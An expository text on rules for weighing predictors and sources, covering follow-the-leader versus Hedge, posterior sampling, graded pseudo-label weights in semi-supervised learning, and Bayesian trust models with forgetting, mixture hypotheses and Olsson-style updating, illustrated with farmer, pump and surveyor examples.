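A learner with two predictors can compare their total losses so far with each other instead of with a fixed number, and follow the predictor with the smaller loss. This rule, called follow-the-leader, is a hard cut-off on the difference between the two losses, because the learner moves all its weight from one predictor to the other as soon as the difference changes sign.

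The rule can fail in every round. Suppose predictor A loses ½ in the first round and B loses 0. In the second round A loses 0 and B loses 1, in the third A loses 1 and B loses 0, and the losses keep alternating this way.

| Round | Totals before the round (A, B) | Leader | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Tie | ½ | 0 | ¼ on average |
| 2 | ½, 0 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
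| 3 | ½, 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1½, 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1½, 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor that has just done well takes the lead, then does badly in the next round. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner loses about 999, while A loses 499.5. The learner's regret, its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight, is therefore about 500. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) uses this sequence to show that the regret of follow-the-leader can reach about half the number of rounds. A learner who tossed a coin each time would have lost about 500, almost as little as A.

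Weather is unlikely to alternate so neatly, but a rival who knows the rule and has some control over the outcomes could produce such a sequence on purpose. A single dishonest adviser can exploit a fixed cut-off in a similar way. Starting from a score of zero, the adviser can be right four times on trivial matters and then wrong once on an important one, which returns the score to zero. The learner gives full weight to all five pieces of advice, including the harmful one, and the adviser can repeat this indefinitely. Graded trust would reduce the weight on the harmful advice but not remove it. A cut-off that rises with the harm a mistake would do, as in Chow's rule, is a better defence.

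Follow-the-leader does well when the data aren't chosen to make it fail. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* shows that its regret is at most the number of times one predictor overtakes another for the lead. If A is always right and B always wrong, A takes the lead after one round and keeps it. Follow-the-leader runs into trouble when the lead keeps changing, as happens in every round of the alternating sequence.

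### Hedge

The Hedge algorithm, also called exponential weights, replaces the jump with a gradual shift. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives it in a form that works for any number of predictors, N:

1. Give every predictor a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick one predictor at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and follow it.
3. Observe the loss of every predictor in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1.
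4. Multiply each predictor's weight by e^(−ε × its loss), where ε (epsilon) is a positive number that sets the speed of learning.
5. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

With two predictors, the probability of following A is

1 / (1 + e^(−ε(total loss of B − total loss of A))).

This is the logistic curve again, with ε as the steepness and the difference between the two records in place of T − θ. As ε grows, the curve becomes a step and Hedge becomes follow-the-leader.

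Hedge's regret has an upper limit for any sequence of losses, and the argument is short. Suppose that in one round Hedge's expected loss is h. The total weight then shrinks by a factor of at most e^(−εh + ε²/8), by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. Let H be Hedge's expected loss over all T rounds. The total weight starts at N, so it ends at no more than N·e^(−εH + ε²T/8). The best predictor, whose total loss is B, ends with a weight of e^(−εB), and one predictor's weight cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

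H − B ≤ (ln N)/ε + εT/8.

The first term is the price of learning slowly, and the second is the price of reacting too strongly to each round. The sum is smallest when ε = √(8 ln N / T), and the regret is then at most

√((T/2) ln N).

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves a simpler bound of √(2T ln N), which is exactly twice as large.

For two predictors over 1,000 rounds, the tighter bound on Hedge's regret is about 19, while follow-the-leader's regret is about 500. On the alternating sequence, Hedge's regret is only about 10. The best ε is about 0.074, and the leader is never more than half a point ahead, so Hedge follows it with a probability of only 51% and expects to lose about 509 in total. The bound grows slowly as predictors are added, reaching about 59 with 1,000 predictors.

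The guarantee holds even if a rival knows the weights and uses them to choose the losses, as long as the rival cannot predict the random pick. But the caution that protects the learner from a rival also slows learning when the choice is easy. If A is always right and B always wrong, follow-the-leader loses ½ on average, from the tie in the first round, while Hedge at the same ε loses about 10 before it has moved almost all its weight to A. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* therefore aims for a strategy that keeps Hedge's worst-case guarantee and is never much worse than follow-the-leader on easy sequences.

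### Randomised reliance

Step 3 of Hedge requires knowing every predictor's loss, even for predictors the learner did not follow. The farmer can observe all these losses, but the pump operator cannot, so the operator needs a rule that also ensures they keep getting evidence about every predictor.

The simplest remedy is to keep using the distrusted controller occasionally. Suppose the operator works the pump correctly by hand 80% of the time, and an early miss has left a 90% accurate controller with a record of 8 hits and 3 misses. An operator who never runs it again makes about 100 more mistakes over the next 1,000 runs than the controller would have. If the operator instead lets the controller run on a random 5% of occasions, it needs an average of 8 trials to bring its hit rate back up to 80%. That takes about 160 runs, during which the operator makes about 15 extra mistakes.

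Exploration of this kind causes extra mistakes when the controller is bad. If the controller is right only half the time, trying it on 5% of occasions adds about 15 mistakes per 1,000 runs. These mistakes continue for as long as the trials do, even after the record leaves no reasonable doubt that the controller is bad. More frequent trials would return a good controller to use sooner but cause more mistakes with a bad one.

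Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, adjusts the rate to the evidence. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. Before each run, the operator draws a random value for the controller's accuracy from its probability distribution given the record. If the value is above 0.8, the operator uses the controller, and otherwise works the pump by hand. The probability of using the controller therefore equals the current probability that it is better than working by hand.

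| Hits and misses, including the first two | Estimate | Hard cut-off at 0.8 | Chance of reliance under posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.80 | Use | 56% |
| 8 and 3 | 0.73 | Do not use | 32% |
| 17 and 4 | 0.81 | Use | 59% |
| 17 and 5 | 0.77 | Do not use | 41% |
| 50 and 50 | 0.50 | Do not use | Practically 0% |
| 90 and 10 | 0.90 | Use | Over 99% |

When trust varies by degree, the operator still uses a good controller about one time in three after the early miss that would have locked it out under a hard cut-off, so the controller has a chance to recover. The miss that flipped the farmer's reliance under the cut-off now lowers it from 59% to 41%. A controller with 50 hits and 50 misses gets almost no further trials, so the total loss from exploring a bad controller grows more and more slowly instead of at a constant rate.

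But running practically no trials is close to lock-out. If an engineer repaired the controller after its hundredth run, an operator using posterior sampling would almost never discover the improvement, because the method gives old and new evidence equal weight. The operator can reduce the weight of old counts over time, which brings back the trials and the losses they cause.

With several predictors, a version of Hedge can also work with selective feedback. The learner divides each observed loss by the probability of having followed that predictor, and counts a loss of 0 for the others. If the learner follows a predictor one time in five, a loss of 1 from it counts as 5, which on average makes up for the four times when the learner didn't see that predictor's loss. These estimates are much noisier than fully observed losses, so the regret bound is larger.

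Some mistakes are too serious to risk for the sake of information, such as flooding a mine by handing its pump to a distrusted controller at random. It is safer to record what the controller would have done while a person runs the pump, and compare the two afterwards. To the extent that this comparison shows whether the controller was right, feedback is no longer selective and the operator does not need to hand over the pump at random.

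### Models that train on their own predictions

Researchers have measured how hard and graded rules compare in semi-supervised learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to classify images or texts from a few correctly labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The program predicts a label for an unlabelled example, called a pseudo-label, and then trains on it as if it were correct. Because the program is both predictor and learner, it needs a rule for how far to rely on its own predictions. If it relies on wrong ones, it learns its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them, which researchers call confirmation bias.

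*FixMatch* (2020) made a fixed cut-off the standard approach. The program predicts a label from a slightly altered copy of an image. If its confidence in that label reaches a threshold, commonly 0.95, the program trains to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. Otherwise, it multiplies the image's error by zero, which also makes the gradient zero, so the program learns nothing from that image in that round.

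Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, describe this threshold as a step function and replace it with a graded weight. Let c be the program's confidence in a prediction, μ (mu) its average confidence on recent unlabelled examples, and σ (sigma) a measure of how widely that confidence varies. A prediction at or above the average gets full weight. Below the average, its weight is

e^(−(c − μ)² / 2σ²).

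If μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.1, a prediction with 80% confidence gets a weight of 0.61, and one with 60% confidence gets 0.01. The program keeps re-estimating μ and σ during training. The confidence needed for a high weight is therefore low at the start, when nearly all its predictions have low confidence, and rises as the program improves.

In a demonstration with only four labelled points, Chen and colleagues found that a high fixed threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. They then compared the two methods on standard image collections, measuring the percentage of test images each method got wrong, averaged over three runs.

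| Image collection | Labelled examples | FixMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 7.47 | 4.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 4.21 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 46.42 | 37.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 22.20 | 22.03 |
| SVHN | 40 | 3.81 | 2.33 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 1.96 | 2.01 |
| STL-10 | 40 | 35.97 | 21.42 |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 6.25 | 5.73 |

The graded weight helps a great deal when labels are scarce but hardly at all when they are plentiful. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, the fixed cut-off is very slightly better with 1,000 labels. SoftMatch also gives more weight to classes the program rarely predicts, so the weighting curve does not account for all of the improvement. However, Chen and colleagues report that removing this adjustment made results only slightly worse.

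Their tests of other weighting curves show that grading alone is not enough. All the results below come from training with 40 labelled examples.

| Weight on a prediction | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off (FixMatch) | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Equal to the stated confidence | 11.4% | 15.3% |
| Fixed quadratic curve | 12.4% | 84.1% |
| Fixed bell-shaped curve | 7.7% | 13.0% |
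| SoftMatch's adaptive curve | 4.9% | 2.3% |

All the fixed graded curves did worse than the cut-off on both collections. With the quadratic curve on SVHN, the program was barely better than guessing among the ten classes. This is probably because these curves give considerable weight to doubtful predictions at the start, when most of them are wrong. A prediction with 50% confidence gets a weight of 0.5 under the second rule in the table and 0.75 under the quadratic curve. A graded rule therefore needs weights that match the program's actual reliability at each stage, and a strict cut-off can be safer than a badly chosen curve.

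Cut-offs can also adapt: FlexMatch, a 2021 method, lowers the threshold for classes that are hard to learn. Chen and colleagues compared methods using 40 labels per dataset. FlexMatch's error on CIFAR-10 was 4.97%, nearly as low as SoftMatch's, but its error on SVHN was 8.19%, more than twice FixMatch's. Chen and colleagues attribute the SVHN result to the many wrong pseudo-labels FlexMatch accepted early in training.

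### Newer results

Confidence alone may not be enough to set a prediction's weight. *CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) points out that two predictions with the same confidence can differ in reliability. Suppose a program gives 80% to "cat" for each of two pictures. For the first picture it gives the remaining 20% to "dog", and for the second it spreads the 20% evenly over nine other animals. Only the first prediction has a strong rival label, but a threshold on confidence treats both alike. CoVar gives less weight to predictions with a strong rival, and the penalty grows with the prediction's confidence.

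Liu and colleagues set the three methods side by side, again by percentage of errors.

| Image collection | Labels per class | FixMatch | SoftMatch | CoVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 8.27 | 5.13 | 4.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 53.43 | 49.58 | 47.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 34.23 | 33.10 | 32.44 |
| SVHN | 4 | 3.62 | 2.92 | 2.34 |
| SVHN | 25 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| STL-10 | 4 | 40.74 | 22.40 | 22.12 |
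| STL-10 | 25 | 9.75 | 7.96 | 8.74 |

Graded weights again have the largest advantage over the fixed cut-off when labels are few, and on SVHN the advantage disappears with 25 labels per class. The comparison between SoftMatch and CoVar is less clear, because SoftMatch performs better on STL-10 when labels are less scarce. Liu and colleagues built CoVar's image classifier on an older program and kept some of its thresholds, so CoVar's results do not come from graded weighting alone.

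Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, kept the cut-off and examined the images it discards. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels and stopped halfway. For each image, they divided its distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the centre of the nearest other class. An image with a ratio of 1 lies on the border between two classes. The average ratio was 0.57 for accepted images and 1.01 for rejected ones, so the cut-off was removing the images that show where one class ends and the next begins.

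Their method trains a small second network to correct the labels of rejected images. The program tests a set of corrections by taking a trial training step with them and checking whether it performs better on images whose labels are likely to be correct. It then returns the most promising rejected images to training, with corrected probabilities in place of the original labels. This resembles Dawid's suggestion of correcting a forecaster's known error instead of ignoring the forecast.

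Jiang and colleagues added the method to five existing programs and tested each in six settings. The error fell in all 30 comparisons, by 1.49 percentage points on average. Some gains are too small to mean much, such as a fall from 53.83% to 53.81%, and each error rate is an average of only three runs. The consistent improvement is better evidence than any single result, though the 30 comparisons are not independent because they use the same three image collections.

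A hard cut-off discards images along with their unreliable labels, but the labels need correcting before the images can be used. When Jiang and colleagues returned rejected images to one of the programs with their original labels, its error rose from 39.6% to 44.5%. Lowering the cut-off did not solve the problem either. On a fixed set of images near class borders, moving it from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 34.2%, while the correction method raised it to 46.1%.

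A cut-off can also distort work done after the learning. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) considers researchers who label their data with a program and then use the labels in a regression, a statistical estimate of how strongly one quantity varies with another. The paper derives an exact formula for the bias that a confidence threshold introduces into that estimate. It describes confidence thresholds as working in practice but having only a heuristic theoretical justification.

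### How often to re-estimate trust

A learner who revises trust often may react to noise, but waiting longer between revisions can mean missing a real change. Suppose the farmer re-estimates a forecaster's accuracy after every 10 daily forecasts, using only those 10, and applies a cut-off of 0.8. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time falls below the cut-off at 7% of these reviews. If the farmer waits for 100 forecasts, the same forecaster falls below it at fewer than one review in a thousand. However, a forecaster whose equipment breaks just after a review can then mislead the farmer for more than three months.

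Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in programs that learn from rewards. Their design, Monitor-Trust-Regulator, has three parts. The monitor records how steadily the program's behaviour develops, for example how much its choice of actions changes from one update to the next. The trust estimator converts that record into a weight between 0 and 1 for each experience, and the regulator multiplies the size of each learning step by that weight. The program receives no information about which rewards are false, so it has to assess them by their effect on its own learning.

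Zhang and colleagues varied the interval between re-estimates of trust and found that an intermediate one worked best. When re-estimates were very frequent, trust followed short-term fluctuations and made learning unstable, and when they were very rare, it lagged behind real changes in the quality of the rewards. They conclude that trust should change more slowly than the beliefs it regulates while still responding to changes in them. They report no figures for this comparison, so it supports only the general pattern, not a particular interval. In their main experiments, they re-estimated trust every 1,000 steps in runs of 300,000.

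Jiang and colleagues tested a related choice, how often to update the network that corrects labels. Without that network, the error was 27.6%. Updating it every 2 training steps gave 23.7%, every 5 steps 20.3%, every 10 steps 22.5% and every 20 steps 22.2%. Updating every 2 steps was the slowest and least effective schedule, although differences of one or two points are within the usual variation between their runs.

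The main experiments by Zhang and colleagues used a simulated two-legged runner. When random values replaced some of the runner's rewards, the program's trust fell, but not to zero, and it recovered after the rewards became reliable again. Trust also recovered in runs where the first 30% of the rewards had the wrong sign. A hard filter that permanently discarded distrusted experience could not have recovered this way.

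The effect on performance was less uniform. With false rewards at random moments, the average score over five runs rose from 805 to 854, a small gain given that scores varied by more than 100 between runs. The lowest score rose much more, from 383 to 634. With false rewards that appeared only when the runner was in certain positions, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

Zhang and colleagues also report that early errors can have lasting effects even after performance recovers. They trained an image classifier with some wrong labels for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps and with correct labels afterwards. Its accuracy recovered to about 98%, but its uncertainty about its answers, which had fallen sharply during the first phase, stayed low. They take this as a sign that the early errors had become locked in. The evidence is weak, because low uncertainty is warranted when a classifier is right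 98% of the time.

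## Trust as the probability that the predictor is reliable

A learner can avoid the jump in trust at a hard cut-off by treating the predictor's reliability as unknown and assigning probabilities to it. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, then determines how much each outcome should change the learner's trust. The pump operator's earlier posterior sampling used one version of this method, which starts from hits and misses.

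### Hits, misses and the Beta distribution

Let x be the share of forecasts that a forecaster gets right in the long run. The farmer does not know x and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. For any given x, the probability of a particular record of h hits and m misses is x^h(1 − x)^m. By Bayes' rule, the farmer's probability curve for x after seeing that record is proportional to the same expression. This curve is the Beta distribution with parameters α = h + 1 and β = m + 1, and its mean is

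T = α / (α + β).

The mean is also the probability that the next forecast will be right, so it can serve as trust. The formula includes one extra hit and one extra miss because the curve starts flat. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) bases a rating scheme for online traders on this formula. A trader with seven good transactions and one bad one has parameters 8 and 2, and a trust of 0.8.

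The width of the curve shows how uncertain the farmer is about x. Its standard deviation is √(T(1 − T) / (α + β + 1)), which shrinks as the record grows. The farmer should therefore treat a forecaster with 4 hits in 5 differently from one with 80 in 100, even though their hit rates are the same.

| Record | Trust | Standard deviation | Chance that x is below 0.6 | Trust after one more miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
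| 4 hits in 5 | 0.714 | 0.16 | 23% | 0.625 |
| 80 hits in 100 | 0.794 | 0.04 | Under 0.01% | 0.786 |

The shorter record leaves trust closer to its starting value of 0.5 and more sensitive to the next outcome. Each outcome changes trust as in the simple updating rule, but with η = 1/(α + β + 1). For the next outcome, η is 1/8 for the first forecaster and 1/103 for the second.

A single decision about a single forecast depends only on the mean of the posterior. The posterior's width also matters under selective feedback, where posterior sampling depends on it, and when the learner combines several forecasts from one source.

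Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, make a similar point about software agents that trade services. One good outcome in two gives the same probability as 100 in 200, so they also record certainty, which is half the total area between the Beta curve and the flat starting line. The farmer's certainty is about 0.41 for the forecaster with 4 hits in 5 and about 0.80 for the one with 80 in 100. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025), which concerns networks where an attacker may control some members, gives newcomers wide starting curves to limit their influence until they have a record.

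### Forgetting

The Beta formula assumes that the predictor's quality never changes. To allow for change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor r, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. At r = 1 the learner weights all outcomes equally, and at r = 0 it uses only the latest one.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give the example of five hits followed by a miss. Without forgetting, trust is 0.86 after the hits and 0.75 after the miss. With a decay factor of r = 0.5, trust is 0.75 after the hits and 0.50 after the miss, so one miss cancels five hits.

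Forgetting also limits how precise trust can become. The remembered outcomes together count as at most 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), outcomes, which is 10 when r = 0.9 and 2 when r = 0.5. A farmer who uses r = 0.9 can therefore never be more certain about a forecaster than ten outcomes would allow, however long the farmer follows the forecasts. Trust cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, so a perfect forecaster would never pass a hard cut-off of 0.95.

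ElSalamouny and colleagues calculated when forgetting is worth this loss, using a hypothetical predictor that moves among four hidden states and succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time, depending on the state. The learner has no reason to forget if the predictor never changes. It also did best by remembering everything when the predictor was more likely to change state than to stay, because recent outcomes were little help in predicting the next one. When the predictor usually stayed in the same state but sometimes changed, an intermediate r worked best, but the right value depended heavily on how often the state changed.

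They prefer a hidden Markov model, which specifies the predictor's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. With this model, the learner can infer the current state from the outcomes and detect a sudden breakdown without discarding the rest of the record, but has to estimate the transition probabilities.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports how the choice of r affected trust among language-model agents that negotiated repeatedly, some of them as adversaries.

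| Forgetting factor | Adversaries detected | Misidentifications | Separation in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 3.9% | 0.178 |
| 0.7 | 89.8% | 2.5% | 0.218 |
| 0.9 | 91.0% | 2.0% | 0.271 |
| 1.0 | 89.8% | 2.0% | 0.296 |

Mild forgetting detected the most adversaries, though only by about one percentage point, and fast forgetting was worse on every measure. All the negotiations used a factor of 0.9. The other rows were recalculated from the same logs, so they do not show how the agents would have behaved if their trust had developed differently.

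### Weighing two probabilities

Counting hits ignores a forecaster's stated confidence. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 51% chance and one who gave it a 99% chance both score a hit. A second Bayesian method, the mixture model, uses the stated probabilities instead.

The learner considers two hypotheses. Either the predictor is reliable and the event has the probability f that the predictor states, or the forecast is worthless and the event has the learner's own probability c. Trust T is now the probability that the predictor is reliable. In this mixture model, a trust of 0.5 means an even chance that the predictor is reliable, whereas a Beta mean of 0.5 describes a predictor no better than a coin flip.

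The combined forecast is the average over the two hypotheses,

Tf + (1 − T)c.

If trust is 0.5, the forecast is 0.9 and one's own estimate is 0.5, this is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7. The trust-weighted average, which the hay example used as a simplification, is therefore exact under these two hypotheses.

If the event occurs, Bayes' rule gives

new T = Tf / (Tf + (1 − T)c) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64.

If the event does not occur, 1 − f and 1 − c replace f and c. The calculation is easier with odds. An event that occurs multiplies the odds of reliability by f/c, and one that does not occur multiplies them by (1 − f)/(1 − c). In the example, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2, so one occurrence raises the odds from 1 to 1.8. If the next such event does not occur, the odds fall to 0.36 and trust falls to 0.26.

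The method raises trust most for forecasters who are confident at the right times. In the table below, five forecasters each name the more likely outcome correctly on 8 days out of 10. The farmer's own estimate is 50% every day, and trust in each forecaster starts at 0.5.

| Probability given to the outcome named | Trust from counting hits | Trust from the mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| 55% every day | 0.75 | 0.63 |
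| 80% every day | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 99% every day | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 95% on five days, all right; 60% on five days, three right | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 95% on five days, three right; 60% on five days, all right | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The forecasters in the last two rows use the same two levels of confidence and have the same number of hits, but one is confident on the days when it is right and the other on days when it is sometimes wrong. A forecaster who states the same figure every day and is right 80% of the time gains the most trust on average by saying 80%. A forecaster who only repeats the farmer's estimate gains no trust, because f/c is always 1.

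Wang and colleagues give confidence a similar role when one agent recommends another. If a provider turns out to be good, a recommender who rated it bad with a certainty of 0.99 loses more trust than one who did so with a certainty of 0.25. They count the first error as 0.99 of an observation and the second as 0.25.

The mixture model also limits how much worse the learner can do than the predictor, even if neither hypothesis is true. The product of the probabilities the learner gave to each day's outcome equals T times the predictor's product plus 1 − T times the product for the learner's unaided estimates, where T is the initial trust. The learner's product is therefore at least T times the predictor's. Total logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of this product, so the learner's loss exceeds the predictor's by at most ln(1/T), however long the record. For an initial trust of 0.5, this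 limit is 0.69. The mixture model is Hedge with ε = 1, a logarithmic loss, and the learner's own estimate as the second predictor.

The forecaster who always says 99% fits neither of the two hypotheses, that a predictor is reliable or that it is worthless. It would be useful to a farmer who read 99% as 80%, yet trust in it falls to almost nothing. The farmer can fix this by adding a third hypothesis, that the forecaster is informative but overconfident. A failed forecast of 100% causes another problem, because it multiplies the odds that the predictor is reliable by zero, and no later success can restore them. The farmer can prevent this by treating every forecast above 99% as 99%, or by allowing a small chance each day that the predictor has changed.

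The mixture model takes a weighted average, which always lies between the two probabilities it combines. If two people with independent evidence are each 75% sure of rain, their combined evidence can justify 90%, but the model stays at 75%. The model therefore fits best when a reliable predictor already has all the learner's information. Principles of deference to experts cover the other cases.

### Whether trust is a decision

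In the mixture model, trust, the forecast and the learner's own estimate determine the learner's credence, so the learner has nothing left to decide. John Wentworth defends this view in his essay *On Trust*. He finds the phrase "I decided to trust her" strange, because people should not decide what to believe. When someone makes a claim, he asks what process led to it and whether that process tends to produce true claims. If Alice says that a drug prevents cancer because she read it in the news, he mostly ignores her. If she is a friend who checks the methods and statistics of papers, he takes her claim as strong evidence that the drug works.

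Wentworth's best guess is that trust, in the ordinary sense, works like an unspoken contract. The listener believes the speaker and will punish her if her claim proves false, which gives her a reason to tell the truth. He doubts that such contracts help much, because many people cannot judge their own claims well enough to keep one, people often do not know they have entered one, and a person who discovers an error has a reason to hide it.

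Several readers replied that trust is an action, or a willingness to be vulnerable. One compared it with stepping onto a rope bridge after estimating its strength. Another pointed to security engineering, where a "trusted" component is one that can break the system's security. A third argued that trusting people means acting on their word without checking it, because checking takes time.

The replies are right about a common use of the word "trust", but that use is closer to reliance than to an estimate of reliability. Wentworth himself puts decisions at the stage where values come in. Forming beliefs still involves some choices, because Bayes' rule does not supply the starting trust, the forgetting factor or the list of hypotheses, and two careful people can choose them differently.

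### Judging a source without outcomes

Trust also needs evidence about reliability, and a Bayesian calculation without it can do worse than a crude rule. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested this with artificial sequences of conflicting reports about a fact that could change. When every report carried the same reliability value, Bayesian updating scored 67.1, while believing the latest report scored 73.5. In a second test, the program was given values that reflected each source's true reliability, which a learner usually has to find out. Bayesian updating then scored 100, and believing the latest report scored 74.3.

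Outcomes are the best evidence of whether a predictor is reliable. The learner also has to trust its observation of the outcome, but a farmer who can see that the hay is wet has little reason to doubt that observation. But for many claims, the learner never observes an outcome. A court, for example, hears a witness on one case and may never learn for certain what happened.

The learner can then rely on the plausibility of the message instead. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. It causes concern if it comes from a close relative, but suggests a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, who was very unlikely to make such a request. Similarly, someone who hears that the Earth is flat should become very slightly less sure that it is round and trust the speaker much less. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics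 and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) studied how people's trust in a source and their belief in its message affect each other.

The philosopher Erik Olsson turned the idea into a formal model. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, set out its two equations. Let C be the credence in a claim and T the mean of the learner's Beta curve for the source's accuracy. After a report that the claim is false,

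new C = (1 − T)C / ((1 − T)C + T(1 − C)).

The learner also multiplies the height of the Beta curve at each accuracy x by (1 − x)C + x(1 − C), the probability that a source of that accuracy would have made the report. The learner then rescales the curve and uses it, along with the new C, for the next report.

A farmer is 90% sure that the beams of an old barn are sound. A surveyor inspects the barn four times and reports rot each time. The farmer's initial trust in the surveyor is 0.67, the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1. The farmer never opens the beams to check. The last column gives the result of applying Bayes' rule to all the reports together.

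| Reports of rot | Credence that the beams are sound, step by step | Trust in the surveyor, step by step | Credence that the beams are sound, all reports together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

After two reports, trust is below one half, so the farmer thinks the surveyor is wrong more often than right. From then on, each report of rot makes the farmer more confident that the beams are sound, even if they are rotten.

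The step-by-step method uses the initial belief twice. The farmer distrusts the surveyor because the beams are probably sound, then concludes that the beams are sound because the surveyor is untrustworthy. The full calculation avoids this by accounting for how the two conclusions depend on each other. In that calculation, n reports of rot reduce the odds of sound beams from 9 to 9/(n + 1), so after eight reports the farmer considers the beams 50% likely to be sound.

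The shortcut also gives too much weight to matching reports. A learner who starts with no opinion and hears five matching reports from this surveyor becomes 99% sure under the step-by-step method, but only 86% sure under the full method.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a different model, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. A distrusted source then loses influence, but its reports never count as evidence for the opposite of what it says. However, a source that contradicts itself even once cannot be perfectly reliable, so a learner who considers all its reports together must ignore it completely. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found some support for this model in the way people revise their opinion of a source.

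### Simulated learners

In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to compare ways of estimating the quality of evidence. As von Sydow and colleagues summarise the results, isolated learners who revised their trust by Olsson's method were about as accurate after ten reports as learners who kept it fixed at 0.66, and slightly less accurate when the source was right more often than not. Neither group could recognise a source that was usually wrong, because without outside information a consistent liar produces the same kind of record as a consistent truth-teller. Learners who started with the true base rate of the claim did somewhat better if they revised their trust.

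Later simulations let the learners talk to one another. In *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), groups of 30, 60 or 90 learners considered one claim for 50 time steps. At each step, a learner had a 10% chance of receiving a report from the world. These reports were right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time. Learners who were more than 80% sure of their view sometimes passed it on to their neighbours. Each learner had a "shadow" that received the same reports from the world but did not communicate. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one member was over 99.9% sure that the claim was true and at least one was over 99.9% sure that it was false.

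Revising trust again made little difference to accuracy, but it increased polarisation, even among learners who never communicated. Communication also increased polarisation, and the combined effect could be larger than the sum of the two separate effects. All of these learners aimed at accuracy rather than at defending an opinion.

Polarisation also rose with group size. Some rise is expected when one extreme member on each side is enough for a group to count as polarised. Hahn and colleagues reply that size had no effect on isolated learners with fixed trust, so communication must be responsible. But those learners could hardly have polarised in a group of any size. At a fixed trust of 0.66, a learner needs eleven more reports on one side than on the other to become 99.9% sure, and each received about five in total. The finding that revising trust polarises isolated learners is stronger,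 because learners who revised their trust and learners who did not received the same few reports.

Von Sydow and colleagues offer a partial defence of Olsson's method. They followed groups of 50 learners over 100 runs in which the claim was always true. Among learners who communicated, those who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but those with fixed trust then caught up, and overtook them when reports were right 66% of the time. Some groups that revised trust had split into lasting camps, in which each side took the other's reports as evidence for its own view. The method may therefore suit a learner who has to act soon and will not use the same trust estimates for long.

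A better remedy is to check a source against something other than the learner's own opinion of the claim. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) does this for agents that pool their detections of physical objects. The system compares each agent's report with a reference built only from the other agents' reports. It also excludes that agent from the reliability estimates used to build the reference, so no agent can corroborate its own report. The method fails if most of the other agents are wrong in the same way, unless the learner has independent grounds for trusting a few of them. MATE therefore recommends including some highly trusted agents that can outweigh unknown ones.

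### Dependence, starting points and computation

Several reports from one source are weaker evidence than the same number from different sources, even if each report comes from a new observation. Reports from one source all depend on its unknown accuracy, so if that accuracy is lower than the learner thinks, each is weaker evidence than the learner assumes. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives the exact calculation.

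The effect is large for a source with a short record. One report from a surveyor who has been right 4 times out of 5 multiplies the odds by 5/2, or 2.5. Ten matching reports multiply the odds by 2.5¹⁰, about 9,500, if they come from ten such surveyors working independently, but by only 91 if they all come from the same surveyor. If nine of the ten reports only repeat the first observation, the factor stays at 2.5.

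Ratings of traders have the same weakness. Jøsang and Ismail require the feedback they add together to be independent, and they describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had earned good ratings, partly by praising each other and partly through earlier honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail suggest, among other things, giving more weight to feedback on expensive transactions so that a trader cannot build a reputation on cheap sales, but this does not address mutual praise.

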